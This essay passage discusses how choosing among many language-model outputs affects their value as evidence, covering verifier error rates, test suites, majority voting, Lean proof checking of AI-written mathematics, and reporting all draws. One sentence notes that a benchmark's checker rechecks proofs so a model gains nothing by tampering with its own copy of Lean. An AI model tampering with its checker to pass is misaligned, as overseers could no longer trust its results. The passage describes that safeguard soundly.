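A curator can object that the comparison with p-hacking does not apply. A p-hacker claims to have tested a hypothesis, but a language model's continuation of a text is only a proposal. Nobody accuses a chemist of bias for dropping six ideas before trying the seventh. If the sociologist was never testing anything, her rerolling could not have biased a test.

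### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone comes to think of an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the terms to Hans Reichenbach and quotes Karl Popper, who thought that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but has no bearing on whether the idea is justified. On this view, an idea is no less justified because it came from a model's two-hundredth output.

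Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton held an older view, that a proper method of reaching a conclusion also supports it, a property the encyclopedia calls "probative force". Rerolling until an output states a particular idea has no probative force, because it produces the idea whether or not the idea is true. The distinction between discovery and justification therefore protects the sociologist only as long as she doesn't treat the way she got her paragraph as evidence for what it says. Once she cites the model's output to a colleague as evidence that people stay because somebody notices their absence, she is offering the discovery as a justification.

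Choosing among many outputs is sound for many uses of rerolling, including fiction. Someone who rerolls an email until it sounds polite already knows what the email has to say. A researcher who wants a new explanation can read twenty, discard nineteen and test the remaining one on real singers.

In 1840, William Whewell divided discovery into a "happy thought", its development and its verification. He believed that no rule could produce happy thoughts and that only a prepared mind would notice one. His account fits brainstorming with a model quite well, since one has to know about choirs to see which of twenty paragraphs is worth an afternoon's work. It fits the sociologist less well because she had her happy thought before she opened the program. The seventh paragraph gave her only a better phrasing and the image of the empty chair.

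Selection can also do some harm before anyone claims to have evidence. Some philosophers put a stage of pursuit between generating an idea and validating it. Norwood Hanson argued that if a hypothesis would explain a surprising fact, there is good reason to develop it. Critics replied that this is too permissive, because several hypotheses usually explain the same fact. The sociologist discarded paragraphs about the pleasure of singing, loneliness in old age, and relief from stress, each of which would also explain why people stay. If she forgets these explanations and writes a survey only about absences, she has made no false claim, but she may miss a better theory.

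### Verdicts and arguments

A text kept from many outputs can contain a verdict, an argument or both. A verdict states a view, such as that people stay in choirs because somebody notices their absence. An argument gives reasons that a reader can check. As calculated earlier, selection can make the verdict worthless as evidence, but it cannot make a valid argument invalid. If the fortieth draw contains a correct proof, the proof is still correct after 39 failed attempts.

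Suppose one of the sociologist's draws includes the argument that absences are easier to notice in a small choir. If being noticed keeps people singing, small choirs should lose a smaller share of their members each year. She can check whether the conclusion follows and look up membership figures. If small choirs do lose a smaller share, the figures support her idea, no matter how many draws it took to find the argument.

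Her search for arguments may still have been one-sided. Suppose there are five independent arguments for her explanation, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and five against it, each with a ratio of 1/1.5. If all ten are independent of one another, they cancel out. But if she rerolls only for support and finds the five favorable arguments, she will multiply their ratios and get about 7.6 instead of 1. She can't discover this error by checking the arguments she found, because they may all be sound and the error comes from the five she never looked for.

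The remedy is to search just as hard for objections. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) builds this search into an automatic procedure for checking solutions. One component generates as many possible errors as it can, working through smaller and smaller pieces of the solution, and another checks whether each error is real. The sociologist could similarly ask for ten arguments against her explanation and check them as patiently as she checked the ones in favor.

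### Selection by a verifier

Checking an argument by reading it still depends on the curator's judgment. Programmers and mathematicians can often use a verifier instead, which is a check that doesn't depend on how a draw feels. Examples are a proof checker and a test suite, which runs a program on sample inputs.

Suppose 5% of the draws for a programming problem are correct, and the verifier passes every correct draw and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 draws, the 50 correct ones pass, but so do about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 51% of the accepted draws are correct. If the verifier passes just 0.1% of wrong draws, about one gets through, and 98% of accepted draws are correct.

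Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general formula for someone who rerolls until a draw passes:

share of accepted draws that are correct = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

Here π is the share of all draws that are correct, T is the share of correct draws that pass, and F is the share of wrong draws that pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass, T/F, is 20 for the first verifier and 1,000 for the second. If T and F are equal, the formula reduces to π. They are equal for a curator whose feeling of rightness is unrelated to the truth, so if 5% of the draws are correct, 5% of the draws she keeps will be correct, however many she rejects.

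More draws raise the chance that at least one passes, but they don't make the verifier stricter. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N draws as the chance that at least one draw passes times the share of accepted draws that are correct. The table applies this formula to the two verifiers above.

| Draws | At least one draw is correct | Accepted answer is correct, F = 5% | Accepted answer is correct, F = 0.1% |
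|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 51% | 91% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 51% | 98% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making more attempts. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on them. One accepted program, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they used only whole numbers. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited tries.

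The best number of attempts was often below ten. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, none of the four models they plotted did best with more than five attempts per problem. The formula doesn't include the number of rejected draws, but a user rarely knows how hard a problem is, and a long search suggests that it is hard. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with 50% of draws correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The verifier again passes every correct draw and 5% of wrong ones. A draw that passes on the first try is then correct 87% of the time, and one that passes only on the tenth try is correct 18% of the time. The number of draws is therefore worth reporting even when a verifier is used to select the output.

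Iyengar later measured how often wrong programs pass the original tests, and found a rate of 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. If 10% of a weak model's programs and 90% of a strong model's were correct, these rates would make 88% of the weak model's accepted programs correct and 97% of the strong model's. The strong model still does better, as Stroebl and colleagues found, but anyone who measured a test suite's error rate on an old model has to measure it again on a new one.

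Adding more checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by 3%, so it did not help. But the same change helped by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions.

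*Verification Trap* (2026) studied cases where a false premise had also shaped the tests that a verifier wrote. With 64 candidate programs, going from 5 to 30 tests hardly changed how often the verifier passed over a correct program on one benchmark, and lowered it by at most about three points on another. A curator who writes her own checklist after settling on her theory has the same problem, because lengthening the list adds more questions based on the same assumption.

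It is also hard to predict from a few draws how well a verifier will choose among many. Dorner and colleagues proved that two verifiers can perform identically when they reject few outputs, then very differently as they become stricter. A check that rejects obviously bad drafts may be useless for choosing among the most convincing ones. An editor's judgment could easily have this weakness, since she has trained mostly on bad drafts.

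### When a proof checker can do the choosing

Mathematical results can be checked unusually strictly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

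About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own language. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. If Lean accepts a proof, readers don't need to know whether the model wrote 10,000 bad proofs first or whether the person who chose it wanted the theorem to be true.

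Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. But Lean checks only what the code states. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the full result.

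A formal statement can also differ from the theorem it appears to state. Xena gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but never accept a proof of it. Somebody still has to compare the statement with the theorem, just as the sociologist had to decide what her hunch meant before she could say whether the alto paragraph supported it. Xena expects the OpenAI proofs to pass such tests, but in November nobody had yet run the tests on many of the papers.

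Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a stricter arrangement for a benchmark of 68 open problems posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They fix the Lean statement of each conjecture before any model sees it. A separate program, Comparator, then accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, or its negation, from permitted axioms. Comparator also rechecks the whole proof, so a model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Users still have to trust Comparator, the sandbox it runs in and Lean's core, where developers have found at least one serious bug.

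Strict checking can take enormous effort. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI model's solution to the Erdős unit distance problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. For an earlier set of research problems, OpenAI relied on people instead and in some cases presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". The formula also applies when the verifier is a mathematician's judgment, but the error rates are harder to measure.

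No program can check whether a paragraph correctly explains why people stay in choirs. The sociologist could usefully have a program confirm that the paragraph cites only surveys that exist, but its explanation could still be wrong.

### What all the draws show together

Without a verifier, a curator can still learn something by keeping every draw. For questions with short answers, the usual method is majority voting, which takes many draws and returns the most common answer. With enough draws, this is almost always the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. If 40% of draws are correct and no wrong answer appears in more than 15%, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If 40% are correct but a single wrong answer appears in 50%, the vote will almost always be wrong.

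Iyengar gives an example from a set of mathematics problems. With enough draws from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%. According to *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), a strong verifier can find rare correct answers that a vote might miss.

Paragraphs are harder to count than numbers because someone has to decide which ones give the same answer. Suppose the sociologist takes 20 draws, and a colleague who doesn't know her idea sorts them by their main explanation. Eleven are about the pleasure of singing, five about friendship, three about habit, and one about being noticed. She can measure the spread with entropy, the average of log₂(1/p) over the draws, where p is the share of draws that give the same explanation. The entropy here is 1.6 bits, about the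 same as for three equally common explanations. It would be zero if all 20 draws gave the same explanation.

She can conclude from this that her explanation is a minority answer for this prompt, and that one draw would have been a poor guide to what the model usually writes. With one draw in 20, the true share of outputs that give her explanation could plausibly be anything from about 0.1% to 25%. Ten in 200 would narrow the range to between 2% and 9%. But more draws would only improve her estimate of how often the model produces the explanation, not of how likely it is to be true, because errors that all the draws share don't average out.

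Outputs can vary widely even when the model isn't uncertain about the facts. If a prompt asks for the opening of a story about a choir, the outputs will differ because there are many good openings. If it asks for the capital of France in a complete sentence, the wording may vary while the answer stays the same. Someone has to decide which differences matter before the spread is informative.

### What restores the information

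The statistical comparison suggests three remedies, namely fixing the number of draws in advance, reporting the count and keeping all the draws. The earlier example shows that these have different effects. In that example, each draw agrees with the sociologist's view 60% of the time if the view is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The table treats the draws as independent.

| What the sociologist reports | Likelihood ratio |
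|---|---|
| An agreeing text, from a search without limit | 1 |
| An agreeing text, chosen from five planned draws | 1.19 |
| The fifth draw was the first to agree, and she stopped there | 0.21 |
| All five planned draws, of which one agrees | 0.21 |
| All five planned draws, of which three agree | 2.6 |

Fixing the number of draws in advance does little by itself. If she plans five draws and shows the one she likes, the ratio is only 1.19. Reporting the count helps only if readers also know the acceptance rule. When she reports taking five draws, the ratio is 1.19 if she picked an agreeing one from a batch, but 0.21 if she stopped at the first that agreed.

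Publishing every draw restores all the information. The two rows with a ratio of 0.21 describe the same record of four disagreeing draws and one agreeing draw. Once readers can see that record, her reason for stopping makes no difference. If the draws shared a bias, the ratios would be less extreme, but they would still match.

Fixing the number of draws in advance is useful mainly because it lets readers notice omissions. If the sociologist reports seven draws and had no plan, they may be all she took or the best seven of thirty. If she wrote down beforehand that she would take ten, readers can see that three are missing. This works only if she writes the plan before trying the prompt or, more strictly, before anyone can use the model.

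How much of this a curator needs depends on what she wants to claim. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's model formalized each argument in Lean, and finding each solution would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. That number doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true, but it matters a great deal for judging how often the model succeeds.

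Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". In their benchmark, they supply the denominator by giving every model one attempt at each of the same 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and reporting every result. In the first runs, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none.

The sociologist can report much less than a benchmark would require. If she uses the paragraph only to introduce her idea, she doesn't have to report anything about the draws. If she wants to mention that a model wrote it, she could add that it was the seventh draw, that she stopped at the first one that stated her idea, and that the other six are available.
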